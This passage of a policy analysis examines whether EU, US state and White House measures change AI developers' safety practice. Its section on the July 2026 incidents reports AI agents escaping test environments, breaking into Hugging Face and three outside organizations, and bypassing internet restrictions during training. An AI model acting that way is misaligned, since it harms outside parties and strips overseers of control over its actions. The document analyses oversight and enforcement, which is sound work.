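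Fines address the commercial rivalry that information alone doesn't change. In the earlier example, each of two rivals was $85 million better off without a safeguard. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million. A 15% chance of paying it would cost $90 million on average, which is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. The same law would apply to the rival if it sold its models in Europe. But fines change companies' decisions only if companies believe that the Commission will detect and punish violations.

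By July 31, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On November 6, it followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

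Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating both companies, which may suggest that the procedure is further along than it is. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations.

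Virkkunen also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and a company can't report what it doesn't know, even when the law requires it to report. The requests have given regulators more documents to examine, but they aren't yet evidence that any company has changed its training or testing because of the law.

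The Commission may also have to defend its authority over testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market and exempts research. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If companies overturned that reading, the Act would have less force over testing, the stage at which the summer's incidents took place.

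### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

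The law mainly addresses the gap between adopting a policy and adhering to it, because a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. The company can still replace the framework with a weaker one, as long as it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

The spread of safety frameworks was well under way before SB 53 took effect, so it is weak evidence that the law changed companies' behavior. Some companies may have acted because they expected a law, but others had started years earlier. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a release or repeated a test because its framework now had legal force.

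New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but gives them 72 hours to report. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Any changes companies made by December 2026 were therefore preparation for the law.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which address a weakness of disclosure rules. A company that describes its own safeguards can omit or overlook a failure, as doctors do when they report their own adherence to guidelines. An outside auditor can compare the description with the company's records. But developers can release several models in a year, so an annual audit may find a problem only after a newer model has replaced the one with the problem. The audit would do more good if it also examined the process the company uses for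 every model.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

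Embedded evaluators could observe training and testing that a company never describes in public, and raise problems before a release. Their usefulness will depend on what they can see, whether they need permission to publish, and whether anyone has to act on their findings. The first evidence that the pledge has changed practice would be the evaluators' own account of what they examined and how the company responded.

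On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company promises controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

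At first, the accord left out much of what was needed to check compliance. On December 3, officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, and agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date.

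These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, but a company can meet the first one by hiring people. The auditor may also start a month before the company must have the standards for judging its controls. If the company writes those standards itself, it could pass an audit by setting them low. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her company sells AI assurance services and could profit from stricter requirements.

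Existing law may give voluntary promises more force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. If a company's public claims about its safeguards proved false, the FTC might treat them as deceptive, even though the accord itself imposes no penalty.

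### What changed after the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies then changed their practice, at least temporarily.

OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These are the companies' own accounts, but a developer that delays a training run loses time against its rivals, so the changes went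 well beyond a new document.

OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a broader pause on training, testing and using its most capable models with outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A researcher who measured only the first few weeks after July would have seen a prompt response and missed the later failure.

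Much of what the companies did was already in published guidance. Anthropic's original policy had included a pledge to pause, and the experts surveyed in 2023 had backed tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The companies also knew that they should isolate agents during risky tests, since they had built environments to do so, but the agents escaped. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. As with many clinical recommendations, the companies knew what to do and agreed with it, but failed when they had to carry it out.

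A general recommendation to isolate agents may still have been too vague to help. An engineer needs to know which connections to block, how to check that the block works, and who must stop the test if it doesn't. The companies could have learned something new from guidance that detailed. Without their internal records, we can't tell whether staff overlooked such instructions or never had them.

The incidents probably did more to cause the pauses than anything published years earlier, because the pauses followed within weeks. But the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in the same period, and the companies faced heavy publicity. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving agents from Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Comparing how those organizations responded could help separate the effect of having an incident from the effect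 of reading about someone else's.

### Objections to binding levers

One objection is that companies will do only what earns the point or satisfies the auditor. British general practices had a similar incentive when payments depended on what they recorded. The early transparency index gave credit for descriptions too broad to be useful, so the concern is realistic. Its researchers then required more specific answers, which makes the index harder to game but also makes scores from different years harder to compare. Keeping a few questions the same each year and varying the rest would preserve some comparison. Auditors could similarly choose some tests without telling the company in advance.

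Box-ticking can also have some value, because a company that must write down its security procedure gives regulators and employees a standard to hold it to. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel where people who work with developers can report violations. A written procedure makes it easier for them to show that the company broke it.

Binding rules could also lock in advice that later turns out to be wrong. The transparency index replaced or revised 91 of its 100 indicators after its second edition, partly because the technology had changed. If legislators had copied the original list into law, companies might still be reporting against it. The European and Californian laws reduce this risk by giving developers some discretion. Developers can meet their European duties without following the code, and California lets them write their own frameworks.

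A company may use that flexibility to choose a weak standard. Vague rules are also harder to follow and enforce, as the Dutch guideline study suggests. A reasonable compromise is to put stable duties in the law, such as testing models and reporting incidents, and leave the technical methods to guidance that experts can revise. This wouldn't solve the problem of weak evidence, but experts could correct a mistake in the guidance without a new law.

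The paperwork may burden small companies more than large ones. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" around their business. The European limit on fines could also be harder on small firms. For a company with turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine of €15 million would be 30% of turnover, ten times the percentage that applies to the largest companies, though regulators can impose less.

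Legislators can also exempt smaller firms from the most demanding rules. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the European Union applies its strictest duties only to the most advanced models. Exempting companies based on revenue is risky, though, because a company with few sales could still train a dangerous model.

Disclosure, at least, seems manageable for smaller companies. Writer and AI21 Labs are much smaller than Google or Meta, yet both scored well above them in the 2025 transparency index. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years. Its business customers may have rewarded that openness, so other small companies might not find the effort worthwhile. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs more than describing it, and a small developer may need outside funding or shared facilities to test well.
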